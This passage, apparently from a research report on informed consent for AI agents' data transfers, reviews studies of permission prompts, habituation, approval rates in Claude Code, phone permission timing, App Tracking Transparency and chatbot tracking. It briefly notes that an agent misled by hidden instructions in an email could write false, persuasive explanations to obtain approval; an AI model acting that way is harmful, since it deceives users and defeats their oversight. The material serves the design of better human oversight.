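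However, the redesign's layout led people to the safe choice without teaching them what the danger was. In a controlled comparison, the old warning had an adherence rate of 30.9%. The new text raised it to only 32.1% in the old layout, but to 58.3% in the new one. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning, and offered two answers. With the new text, 49% chose the right one, about as many as would have by guessing.

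The success of these warnings is hard to copy in agents' prompts. Most Chrome users saw one SSL warning a month or fewer, so they had little chance to get used to them. A browser can also recommend leaving the site, because that is nearly always the safer choice. An agent's developer cannot recommend refusal in the same way, because users want most of the transfers they request, and refusing every time would stop the assistant from doing its job.

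### What an approval rate can show

The largest body of data on agents' prompts comes from Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a task, users reject it 39% of the time. According to Anthropic, this contrast suggests that many users approve individual prompts by reflex.

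That may be true, but these figures can't show it. A plan is a draft, open to changes, while a command often carries out a step the user has already accepted. Careful users would also approve most commands if most were fine.

The earlier example of 100 prompts showed that the same approval rate can come from good answers or bad ones. The rate can also leave it unclear whether the user read any of the prompts. Suppose an agent shows a user 1,000 prompts, and on reflection she would refuse 20 of them. The table compares two ways she could reach an approval rate of 97%.

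| How she answers | Approvals | Unwanted requests she refuses | Wanted requests she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt, but is a little too cautious | 970 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 980 |
| Reads nothing and refuses 3% at random | 970 | about 1 of 20 | about 29 of 980 |

She has nearly perfect control the first way and almost none the second. A user who approved everything would score 100%, two points above someone who answered every prompt correctly.

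An approval rate is evidence of mistakes only when it is higher than the share of requests that people want. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were unwanted, 970 approvals would include at least 70 mistakes. For real prompts, researchers rarely know how many requests were unwanted.

A planted test removes this difficulty. The researcher inserts a request that the user clearly ought to refuse and counts how many people refuse it. The careful reader in the table would refuse it almost every time, and the random clicker about 3% of the time. But someone who refused everything would get a perfect score, so the researcher also has to count how many wanted requests people turn down to see whether they can tell good requests from bad ones.

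### The planted test in Claude Code

Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

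Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic reports that its permission classifier, software that allows or denies actions in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

If the user with 1,000 prompts performed like the average tester, she would let through about 17 of the 20 unwanted requests. This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate.

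Habituation would produce a fall like the one from 17% to 5%, but so would fatigue. A difference between testers might also produce it, if those who had got through 50 prompts by the time of the test were also the ones who clicked fastest. Repetition within the session cannot be the main reason for the poor result, because about 83% of testers missed the command even early on. They either arrived with a habit of approving prompts or missed the command for some other reason.

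One possible explanation is that they felt safe, since they were working in a test environment where a destructive command would not damage their own work. Early browser studies had the same problem. Akhawe and Felt report that when researchers repeated one laboratory study of SSL warnings, more than 40% of the participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. Some felt protected in the laboratory, and others wanted to finish the task. Field data later showed people heeding warnings far more often, although the warnings had changed in the meantime.

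Some testers may also have read the command without understanding what it would do. Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, but ordinary ones can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. Its examples include a short command that looks like routine installation but runs whatever code is in a file. Reading that prompt more carefully would not have helped much.

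Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that made its classifier the default for most subscribers, and the case for the classifier is stronger if people review prompts badly. In an earlier, more reserved post, Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

Finally, the testers judged computer commands rather than transfers of personal data. A user who cannot interpret a command might react at once to the words "send your hospital letter to OpenAI". The 13.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people would catch an unwanted transfer on a phone. The fall over the session is more likely to apply to phones too, since it matches what Vance and colleagues observed with phone permissions.

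### Ordinary users with plainer prompts

An independent experiment had a much better result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the day's tasks required.

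This group blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they could tell the two apart. But they were unreliable with personal data. Twelve of the 34 let the agent read private messages it did not need, and twelve let it read recent bank transactions.

The conditions in Yan's study were more favourable than in Anthropic's. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, the recipient or the amount of money. Participants saw only 18 prompts over a few minutes, so they had little time to get used to them. More than a third of the actions were excessive, while Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command per session. Yan had also asked participants about actions of this kind beforehand, which may have made them more alert. A real assistant would keep prompting people over a longer period, and a smaller share of its prompts would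 probably be for unwanted actions.

Better prompts may reduce effort as well as errors. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a log of an agent's actions with a screen that presented the same evidence but spelled out the consequences. With the screen, participants gave fewer unsafe approvals, understood more and decided faster. The sample was small, so the size of the difference in approvals is uncertain.

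People who use agents at work say they pay more attention to some permission prompts than others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. Almost half (47.7%) said they read the prompts carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests.

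These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have grown careless than say so. Rationing attention works only when dangerous requests look dangerous. A request to delete files stands out, but "Use Mail to complete this task?" might involve a parcel notification or a diagnosis.

### Turning the prompts off

Many users respond to frequent prompts by getting rid of them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. It also found that 62% of users had at some point chosen "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

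Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without approving each action. Some users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a single session. In interviews by Salerno and colleagues, one practitioner complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

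A user who chooses "always allow" has decided to give standing permission. That decision may be reasonable, but she makes it when she mainly wants the interruptions to stop. This differs from habituation, in which a user still gets prompts but fails to take them in.

People who stop approving each of an agent's actions can still supervise it. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of how people work with its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps, compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance,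 while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

If that is right, they now watch the agent's behaviour more than the prompts. This can work well for programming, where a developer can often undo a bad change to a file, but it works poorly for personal data, because interrupting an assistant cannot undo the sending of a letter.

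## Timing: what changes to Android and iOS show about when to ask

If frequent prompts wear out people's attention, one remedy is to ask less often. Google and Apple have tried asking for permissions once before installation, once at first use, and again at intervals. Researchers studied several of these changes on phones that people used every day, so the results show what happens when the timing of requests changes.

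### A list before installation

Early versions of Android asked for all of an app's permissions at once, before installation. After a user pressed "Download" in Google's app store, a final page listed the permissions the app wanted, such as reading contacts or sending text messages. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people noticed and understood this list. They surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 others in a coffee shop, watching them install apps on their own phones. One task was to find and install a coupon app. The interviewers did not mention permissions until the participant had passed the final installation page, and then asked what had been on it.

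Of the 24 participants who could be scored, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew that the page listed them, and ten did not know the list existed. In the online survey, a similar share (17.5%) said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

The survey also showed each person three permissions and asked what they allowed an app to do. Only 8 of 302 people got all three right under strict marking, which required them to tick every correct answer and no wrong ones. About half of the answers included something correct, but some of the mistakes were serious. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". Almost as many people thought this permission let the app charge their credit card (32%) as knew that it let the app make calls (35%).

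The timing probably made this worse. By the time the list appeared, the user had compared apps, read reviews and pressed "Download", so she had almost decided to install the app. She had not yet used any of its features, so nothing on the page connected a permission to a feature. About 90% of apps requested at least one permission, so a request was rarely a sign that an app was unusual. Three participants said they used to read the list but had stopped.

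The list did help a minority. One in five of the coffee-shop participants could describe in detail a time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. The list also let people refuse before an app had collected anything, which no later design does as completely.

### A prompt at first use

In 2015, Android 6.0 moved the permission request to when an app first tries to use the permission. iOS already worked this way for data such as location and contacts. The user can refuse one permission and keep the app. The system applies her answer whenever that app requests the same permission again, unless she changes it in the settings. If she agrees, she is therefore still giving a standing grant, but she gives it while doing something that may explain the request.

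Two large field studies recorded how people responded to these prompts on their own phones. The first, *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017), followed 157 people in the US for six weeks. An app asked them to explain many of their decisions right after making them.

Users granted 84% of requests. In 68% of the grants, one reason they gave was that they wanted a feature that needed the permission. The most common reason for refusing, given in 41% of refusals, was that the app shouldn't need the permission. In only 10% of grants, users said they had wanted the screen to go away. Some people who had tapped without thinking may have given a better reason when asked, but the answers suggest that many were judging whether the request made sense.

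Right after granting a permission, participants said in 10% of cases that they minded the app having it. At the end of the study, Bonné and colleagues asked participants about permissions already active on their phones, and they were not at all comfortable with 29% of them. Second thoughts may explain part of the difference, and so may the wording of the questions. The later questions described a concrete consequence, such as an app seeing the user's photos, while the earlier ones named only the permission, such as "storage".

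The second, much larger study, *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021), tracked 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days each and recorded about 36,000 decisions. People refused 16.7% of requests, almost the same share as in the earlier study, though average refusal rates ranged from 12% in the US to 33% in Hong Kong.

Cao and colleagues also asked participants which permissions they expected an app to request. At installation, their predictions for the six most common permissions were right only 7% to 20% of the time, mostly because they expected requests that never came. When a prompt appeared during use, participants said they had expected it in 72% of cases. Hindsight may have inflated that figure, but it fits the idea that people can judge a request better during a task than before they have opened the app.

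People refused unexpected permission requests more often (26.9%) than expected ones (12.2%). They also refused less often when the app explained why it wanted the permission (7.1%) than when it did not (15.4%). Both differences held after the researchers controlled for the person, the app and the type of permission.

An explanation can persuade users to agree even if it is false, so the lower refusal rate doesn't show that they understood the requests better. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps which found that many of the apps' stated purposes were incorrect.

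People seldom went back to change an answer. They made only 8% of their decisions in the settings menu, and 40% of those withdrew a permission, so withdrawals made up about 3% of all decisions. Yet "I can always grant it afterwards" was the most common reason for refusing in this study. This is an argument for a default of "no", because users find out that they have refused too much when a feature fails, but may never find out that they have granted too much.

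### When the first answer stops fitting

These studies show how people answer a prompt, but not whether they would give the same answer the next time the app requested the data. To find out, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week (*Android Permissions Remystified*, 2015). The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources.

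Three quarters of the requests came when the user had no visible sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off. In one case, while a participant played Solitaire, Spotify scanned in the background for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location. Apps made 213 requests an hour per person for a dozen sensitive permissions alone, too many for a phone to ask about each one.

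At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request, and asked whether they would have blocked the request. Participants would have blocked 35% of these requests. Their usual complaint was that the data had nothing to do with the app's purpose. One said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." Participants would have blocked 29% of the requests made while the app was visible and 43% of those made while it was not.

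When the same person judged two requests from the same app for the same permission, the two answers matched only about half the time. If the app was visible both times, or hidden both times, they matched 84% of the time. Asking once for when an app is on the screen and once for when it isn't therefore seemed like a simple improvement.

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), by Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, tested that idea in a longer study of 131 people, who took part for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone picked a request that an app had just made and asked the user whether she would have allowed it. Across 4,224 answers, participants said they would have refused 60% of the requests.

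The researchers then simulated different policies. For the first-use policy, they applied each person's first answer about an app and a permission to later requests of the same kind, and compared it with the person's actual answers to those requests. For the install-time policy, they counted every request as allowed, because Android allowed an app's requests once the user had installed it.

| Policy | All users | Users whose answers varied | Users who nearly always gave one answer | Prompts per person |
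|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at installation | 25.0% | 44.1% | 6.0% | 0 during use |
| Ask once per app and permission | 84.6% | 64.5% | 93.3% | 12.3 |
| Ask again when the app's visibility differs | 83.3% | 64.3% | 92.9% | 15.8 |
| Ask once per permission, for all apps | 82.1% | 58.0% | 95.5% | 3.8 |

The percentages are the share of requests on which the policy matched the median user's own answer. Asking at first use was far more accurate than asking at installation. But the median doesn't show how much users differed. Just over half of the participants allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, so almost any policy works for them. The other 47% varied their answers with the circumstances, and for them the first answer was wrong more than a third of the time.

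Asking again when visibility changed did not help, despite the promising result of 2015. The later study deserves more weight because it had more people and ran longer. Its results suggest that the circumstances people care about are too varied for one extra category to capture. Wijesekera and colleagues later built software that predicts a user's answers instead of asking for them.

Some caution is needed with these numbers. The prompts told people that their answers would not affect the phone, so refusing had no downside. This may partly explain why they wanted to refuse 60% of requests, while people with real prompts refused about 16%. The two sets of requests also differed. More than half of the 4,224 questions concerned Wi-Fi information, often from apps that the user was not looking at. Someone who always gives the same answer might have a settled view or might not be reading the prompts.

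The first-use figure may also overstate how well asking on first use works. On real phones, a prompt can appear when an app does something harmless, such as checking which location services the phone has. Wijesekera and colleagues report that 79% of first requests revealed no sensitive information. If the user agrees at that point, the phone doesn't ask again when the app later reads her actual location.

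### Permissions that cover less or run out

Google and Apple have since added ways for users to grant apps limited access. Android 10 let users share their location only while using an app, which directly addresses the problem of hidden requests. About 11% of the participants in Cao and colleagues' study had this version, and two thirds of their location grants were limited in this way. They refused location about as often as people with older versions did (17% compared with 15%). So the new option seems to have attracted mainly people who would otherwise have granted full access, which is what a privacy designer would hope for.

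Another change lets people grant permission for one occasion only. Cao and colleagues asked people after each grant whether they would have preferred to make it temporary, and 24% of the time they said yes. People felt comfortable with 36% of these grants, compared with 53% of the grants they were content to leave in place. Android 11 then introduced one-time permission for location, the microphone and the camera. This reduces the damage from a hasty yes, but the prompt comes back the next time and takes more of the user's attention.

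Automatic reset avoids that problem. Android withdraws permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for several months, without asking her first. She loses little, because she wasn't using the app and can grant the permission again if she returns to it. But the reset doesn't affect the apps she opens every day, which may well collect the most data.

Reminders ask users again about a permission that an app is already using. iOS tells users from time to time that an app has been reading their location in the background, shows the places on a map, and asks whether to continue. Users can make a better-informed choice than they could at the original request, because they can see what the app has done instead of imagining what it might do. However, the reminder comes after the app has read the location. Wijesekera and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that telling people which app used a resource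 helps most when they can reverse the result, and users can't take back a location that an app has already sent.

Both systems also let users share an approximate location instead of an exact one, which is enough for a weather forecast. The experimental system *SmarPer* (2017) extended this approach to several kinds of data by adding an "obfuscate" option, which gave the app partial information, to the usual "allow" and "deny". Participants chose it in almost a third of their decisions, and 73% found it useful. With only "allow" and "deny", they would have had to share too much or too little in those cases. Similarly, the user with the hospital letter wants to share the dates but not the diagnosis.

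### Choosing the item as permission

With a picker, people give permission by choosing what to share, so the app doesn't need a separate permission prompt. When someone wants to send a photo, the app opens the phone's photo picker. The picker shows her the whole library, but the app receives nothing until she selects a picture, and then only that one. Contact pickers do the same for names and numbers.

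This idea comes from *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), in which Roesner, Kohno and colleagues set out to let users grant access through what they were already doing, without a permission list or an interruption. They used "access control gadgets", which are buttons that appear inside an app but belong to the operating system. A camera app, for example, places the system's camera button on its own screen. When the user presses the button, the system gives the app access to the camera. It first checks that the press is genuine, so the app cannot press the button for her.

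The same year, *How to Ask For Permission*, by Felt, Egelman and colleagues, proposed guidelines for matching each permission to a way of granting it, to reserve prompts for cases where no other method would work. According to Wijesekera and colleagues, Felt and colleagues concluded that a phone could grant most Android permissions automatically and that only 16% called for a prompt during use. Felt and colleagues had reason to distrust prompts. Their slides cite a 2010 study in which 95% of participants consented to fake Windows security dialogs.

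Pickers meet several conditions of informed control at once. The user cannot approve without noticing, because she has to find the item herself. She knows which data the app will get because she is looking at it, and her approval covers only that item. She may still not know where the app will send it.

But they only work when the user starts the process. Wijesekera and colleagues argue that a phone could not tie every sensitive request to a tap, because there are far too many requests and apps have legitimate reasons to use data when the user hasn't tapped anything. For example, a navigation app has to keep reading the phone's location while the driver watches the road.

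### App Tracking Transparency

Most phone permissions control whether an app can get data from the phone. App Tracking Transparency (ATT) covers tracking across different companies' apps and websites, which is usually done to target advertising or measure its results. Since April 2021, Apple has required other companies' apps to ask the user before tracking her this way. She can choose "Ask App Not to Track" or "Allow", and her answer stands for that app until she changes it in the settings. She can also turn off all such requests with a single setting, which refuses them in advance.

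Estimates of how many people agree to tracking vary widely, in large part because analysts divide by different numbers. Suppose 1,000 people install a game. 300 have switched off all tracking requests, and another 200 abandon the game before it asks. The remaining 500 see the prompt, and 250 allow tracking. The opt-in rate is 50% among people who saw the prompt, about 36% among those who had not switched off requests, and 25% among everyone who installed the game. An advertising firm might quote the first figure and a privacy group the last, and both would be correct. Estimates also depend on the mix of apps and when each app asks.

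A refusal does not end all tracking. The phone withholds its advertising identifier, a code that lets different companies recognise the same device. But an app can still use data about what the user does inside it, since Apple defines tracking as following people across other companies' services. A company might also recognise a phone from a combination of details such as its model, language and network address, or match an email address the user has typed in. Apple's rules forbid apps to do this without permission, but the phone cannot reliably prevent it. The button's wording is therefore accurate, because much of the refusal is a request that works only if the app complies.

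The prompt largely does not cover Apple's own advertising. According to AppleInsider, Apple says its system for identifying which ads led to sales does not track people across apps and so requires no consent. This difference in treatment led to a series of competition cases.

- France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy fined it €98 million that December for what its authority called a "serious" violation. ZAW (2026), a German advertising trade body that opposes Apple's policy, adds that authorities in Poland, Portugal and Brazil have opened cases too.
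- In Germany, the Bundeskartellamt, the competition authority, took the preliminary view in February 2025 that Apple may have broken the law by holding other companies to stricter rules for consent than it applied to itself.
- The German case ended in August 2026 without a fine being the point of it: Apple gave binding commitments to redesign the prompt. It has four months to make the changes, which will stay in force for seven years under an independent monitor, as iClarified (2026) reports.

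The authorities objected to who had to ask and how, not to asking itself. For example, in a post quoted in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026), the writer Nick Heer notes that the ATT prompt puts the refusal at the top, while Apple's prompt for its own personalised ads puts it at the bottom.

Under the German commitments, Apple will remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking". Apps will get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want to personalise advertising, according to PPC Land (2026), and will be able to combine Apple's question with the one that data protection law already requires. Combining them should save some attention, because people now answer two questions about much the same thing. The effect of the longer explanation is harder to judge. The president of the Bundeskartellamt said that people who refuse must be able to make an "equally free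 and informed decision" as those who agree. But 4,000 characters is about 650 words, written by a company that earns money when people agree. Cao and colleagues found that even ordinary explanations were associated with half as many refusals.

In September, Apple described a new prompt for the EU, which will arrive with iOS 27.2. Belfiore (2026) reports in *En Europe, Apple sera un peu moins alarmiste sur ces apps* that the prompt will be compulsory in five countries. Apple will also change the timing by letting apps ask again one year after a refusal, as Rijo (2026) explains in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*.

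A single app that asks again once a year won't cause much habituation, and some people will have changed their minds. But if a yes lasts until the user withdraws it, while a no lasts only a year, mistaken yeses will accumulate. Suppose 30% of people agree at first, nobody's wishes change, and at each yearly repeat one in ten of those still refusing taps "Allow" by accident. If none of them notices and reverses it, 59% will have given permission after five repeats.

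### Asking once and asking every time

The phone studies allow a rough comparison based on 1,000 requests for sensitive data and a user who, like the participants in the 2017 study, would want to refuse 600 of them.

If the phone asks at first use, that study's median results imply it would allow 66 requests she did not want (6.6%) and block 50 that she did (5.0%). No study has shown people 1,000 real prompts for comparison, but Vance and colleagues' experiment with app warnings can serve as a substitute. The students in it rejected 87% of risky apps at the start. After three weeks, those whose warning always looked the same rejected 55%.

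| When the phone asks | Prompts | Unwanted requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| At installation | None during use | 600 |
| At first use | About 12 | 66 |
| Every time, if she is as attentive as the students at the start | 1,000 | 78 |
| Every time, if she is as attentive as the students after three weeks | 1,000 | 270 |

She would have to catch more than 89% of the unwanted requests to beat the first-use prompt. The students caught a smaller share even when they were fresh, and they saw fewer than five warnings a day. In the 2017 study, apps made a sensitive request about every six seconds, so 1,000 would arrive in 100 minutes. Answering them at five seconds each would take 83 of those minutes.

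For someone whose answers depend on the circumstances, however, the first-use policy would get about 355 of 1,000 requests wrong, counting both kinds of error. Asking every time would let through 270 unwanted requests if she did as badly as the students at their worst, so it could still make fewer errors if she seldom refused a request she wanted. People who vary their answers have the most to gain from being asked each time, for as long as they can keep reading the prompts.

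The two methods also fail in different ways. With a first-use prompt, a user may read the question carefully and answer it correctly, but she has no chance to reconsider when the situation changes. For example, she lets an app use her location to find nearby shops, and the app later uses the same permission to choose advertisements. One answer can settle hundreds of later requests, and better wording would not fix this because the phone never prompts her again. With a prompt every time, she has the chance to reconsider but misses it because the request that matters looks like all the others, which a more precise first question would not change.

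### From phone permissions to agents

Some of these lessons apply to AI agents with little change. An agent should ask when a task needs the data, since people judge requests better when they can see what prompted them. Permission should cover only the current task unless the user chooses more, and it should lapse when she no longer uses it. Agents also demand less of her attention than a phone would if it asked about apps' data requests every few seconds. An agent writing to an employer might need to send personal data to a remote model only a handful of times, although a long programming session can produce hundreds of prompts.

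The main difference between phones and agents is that a phone permission covers a fixed resource. Location is the same kind of data each time an app reads it, even if the reason changes. An agent's permission to send "mail" might cover a parcel notification or a diagnosis, and the agent may send it to a different company each time. In the phone studies, people's first answers failed to predict later ones more than a third of the time among those who distinguished between requests, although only the circumstances had changed. With agents, the content, recipient and purpose can also change, so a first answer will probably be a worse guide.

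It is also unclear what "first use" would mean for an agent. Android can ask once for each pair of app and permission because it has a short list of permissions. A developer could treat "send mail to OpenAI" as one permission, but then consent for the parcel notification would also cover the hospital letter. If the categories were narrow enough to separate the two, almost every request would be a first use, and the agent would ask nearly every time.

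"Only while using the app" does not work well for agents either. It works for phone apps because people can usually tell whether an app is open, and they object more to requests from apps they cannot see. An agent often works after the user has put the phone down, when it is still carrying out her request but she isn't watching it.

Explanations are riskier when an agent writes them. An app's developer writes one explanation for all users, and a regulator or journalist can check it. An agent could write a new, persuasive explanation for every request, and it could be false if hidden instructions in an email had misled the agent. It would be safer for the operating system to identify the document and the recipient from what it can observe, and to keep the agent's explanation separate.

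Pickers would need the largest change, because people use an agent partly to avoid finding the letter themselves. The agent could search on the device and display the letter, and the user could then select the lines with the dates. Only those lines would go to the remote model, so the user would still give permission by choosing what to send. This would not work if the phone needed the remote model to find the letter, because the mail would leave the device before the user had anything to choose from.

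## Understanding: what users know about where their data goes

The second condition of informed control is that the user understands which data would be sent, to whom and for what purpose. A user who picks out the lines with the dates herself knows what she is sending, but she may not know what happens to them afterwards.

### Six questions about one transfer

Before the hospital letter goes to a remote model, the user needs to know what the system will send, who will receive it, how long the recipient will keep it, whether people may read it and whether it will be used to train a model. She also needs to know what someone could infer from the letter, a question that is easy to forget. A letter that names no illness may still carry the letterhead of a cancer clinic. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier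 research in which language models inferred personal attributes from innocuous text with up to 85% accuracy.

Prompts answer few of these questions. According to The Eastleigh Voice, Apple's Google Cloud prompt says that data will go securely to Google Cloud to complete the request and asks whether to continue, so the user learns the recipient and a general purpose. The older Siri's prompt only asks whether the user wants to use ChatGPT. Apple's rules for other companies' apps also focus on the recipient. Cult of Mac reported that developers must tell users when an app will share their personal data with another company, including an AI company, and get explicit permission first.

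Most of the other answers are in privacy notices. The table compares Apple's notice for Pages with Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying questions and answers. For Gemini, the answers depend on a setting called Keep Activity.

| Question | Pages feature on Google Cloud | Gemini, Keep Activity on | Gemini, Keep Activity off |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes? | The request, attachments, and details such as time zone and device type | Prompts, files and data from connected apps | The same |
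| Who receives it? | Google Cloud | Google, and outside reviewers for some chats | The same |
| How long do they keep it? | No storage unless the law requires it | 18 months by default, or up to 3 years for reviewed chats | 72 hours, or up to 3 years for reviewed feedback |
| May people read it? | Not stated | Yes, some chats | Yes, for safety or after feedback |
| Does it train models? | No | Yes | Not unless the user sends feedback |
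| What could it reveal? | Not explained | Not explained | Not explained |

The name "Keep Activity" suggests a list of past chats, so a user could easily miss that the setting also controls training. Even with it off, she might accidentally show the letter to a reviewer by sending feedback about a clumsy draft, because along with the feedback Google collects the last 24 hours of her chats, including any files and data from connected apps. Google disconnects reviewed feedback from her account, but a hospital letter may still identify her.

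### What people believe

Kwesi and colleagues surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each participant considered four of nine privacy controls, such as a delete button or a way to opt out of training. For each control, they imagined a new chatbot that had it, rated how protected they would feel, and explained their answer.

One control let users choose whether the AI ran on their own device or in the cloud. Comments from 33 people showed they were confused about it. One thought it meant continuing a conversation on another device, and another took it for a speed feature. If the researchers spread the controls evenly, about 157 people saw this one, so roughly a fifth were confused. The share among users is probably higher, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed to pick the right definition for two or more of the controls they saw.

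Participants also felt much less protected by on-device processing than by a delete button. The odds of a higher protection rating were about a third as large for on-device processing. Many participants worried about a partner or relative looking through their phone, and deleting a conversation helps with that in a way that local processing doesn't. On-device processing seems to offer better protection from the company, which has nothing to delete if the data never reaches it.

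The training opt-out made people feel least protected. Some did not know what training involved, and one was unsure whether it "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Others had not realised that companies might train on their conversations until they read about the opt-out. A company that explains its practices honestly may therefore seem less safe than one that does not disclose them.

Chatbot memory causes similar confusion. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes three places where information can be. Some is in the model's weights, which are set during training and do not change with ordinary use. Some is in the current conversation, which the model can use only while it fits in the context window. The rest is in logs and profiles that the company stores outside the model and can add to later prompts.

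People often confuse a chatbot's memory with model training. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some participants thought that a chatbot remembered them by training on their chats. The feature they were discussing actually looks up stored notes and adds them to the prompt. Someone who confuses the two might turn memory off and assume she has also opted out of training.

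*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found a different mistake in real chat logs, where some users referred to earlier sessions as if the model could recall them. One user asked whether it remembered their last conversation, was told that it did not, and moved on. That answer could create a new misunderstanding, because a company may still store conversations that its model cannot recall.

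Students in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) were unsure how long chatbot companies keep data and what they do with it. One student contrasted them with Google, whose use of data for targeted advertising seemed obvious. These studies of memory and storage show which mistakes people make, but not how common each one is.

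### Whether better wording helps

Research on phone permissions gives clearer error rates. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed 359 phone users four permission prompts each and asked what the app could do if they agreed. Only 6.1% got everything right, though one missed answer was enough to fail, as in Felt and colleagues' earlier test of Android's installation list. But 62% of Android users and 70% of iPhone users also ticked something that a permission did not allow.

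Respondents found broad permissions especially hard to understand. Android described its phone permission only as letting an app "make and manage phone calls", and 76% did not realise that it also gave the app the phone's unique ID. Only 10% understood everything the permission allowed, compared with 80% for location. Even fewer understood a much narrower permission for call logs, so breadth alone doesn't explain the difference. A user asked to let an agent "use Mail" has to guess at least as much about what that allows.

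Clearer choices may help users understand where their data goes. By the time of the survey, iPhone prompts offered "Allow only while in use" as an alternative to constant access to location. Shen and colleagues found that 83% of iPhone users understood that "Always allow" included access while the app was in the background. In a 2013 study, before prompts mentioned this, only 17% of users knew that apps in the background could have the same access as apps on the screen. The two studies involved different people and questions, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But seeing the two options side by side could have taught users about background access in a way that a single "Allow" button did not. An assistant could similarly offer "Use the model on this phone" next to "Send to a company that can read this letter".

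Shen's team then tested whether extra information changed people's decisions. They asked 1,200 people to allow or deny permissions in three imagined situations, showed them one more fact about the app, and let them answer again. Among people who had first said yes, a warning about sending data to a server changed between 11% and 35% of answers, depending on the situation and type of phone. A poor app rating changed between 26% and 62%, and had more effect than the server warning in five of the six comparisons. The information that matters most for privacy may therefore not be what influences people most. Shen and colleagues suggest that people may already assume that apps send their data to servers, in which case the warning told them little new.

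People who understood a permission were less likely to grant it. The difference was statistically significant in three of six comparisons, at 8 to 10 percentage points. This does not prove that understanding made them more careful, because cautious people may read more closely.

Users may also not know who wrote the explanation they see. On iPhones, the app's developer writes the reason that appears inside Apple's permission box, but 55% of iPhone users in the survey did not know this. Most of them thought it came from the system. If an agent writes part of a prompt, the phone will have to label those words as the agent's, because putting them in a separate sentence will not be enough.

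### Recipients that the user never hears about

Even a user who reads everything on the screen may not learn about every recipient of their data. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbot websites and examined network traffic to record where each site sent data.

Seventeen of the sites shared information with at least one outside company. Fifteen sent the conversation's web address or identifier to advertising, analytics or social media companies. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what visitors see so a website's owner can replay it. These recordings also included the user's name and email address.

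All 20 sites' privacy policies said that the company might collect and use data for purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight did not name the outside companies that the researchers observed. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn named some recipients but left out Clarity.

A larger study found that the problem extends to services for health, education and legal advice. For *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 platforms in May and found that 21 sent conversation titles to trackers, outside services that record what people do online. Nine sent the user's exact words. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that exposed titles or prompts, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address, so a tracker could link the conversation to a person.

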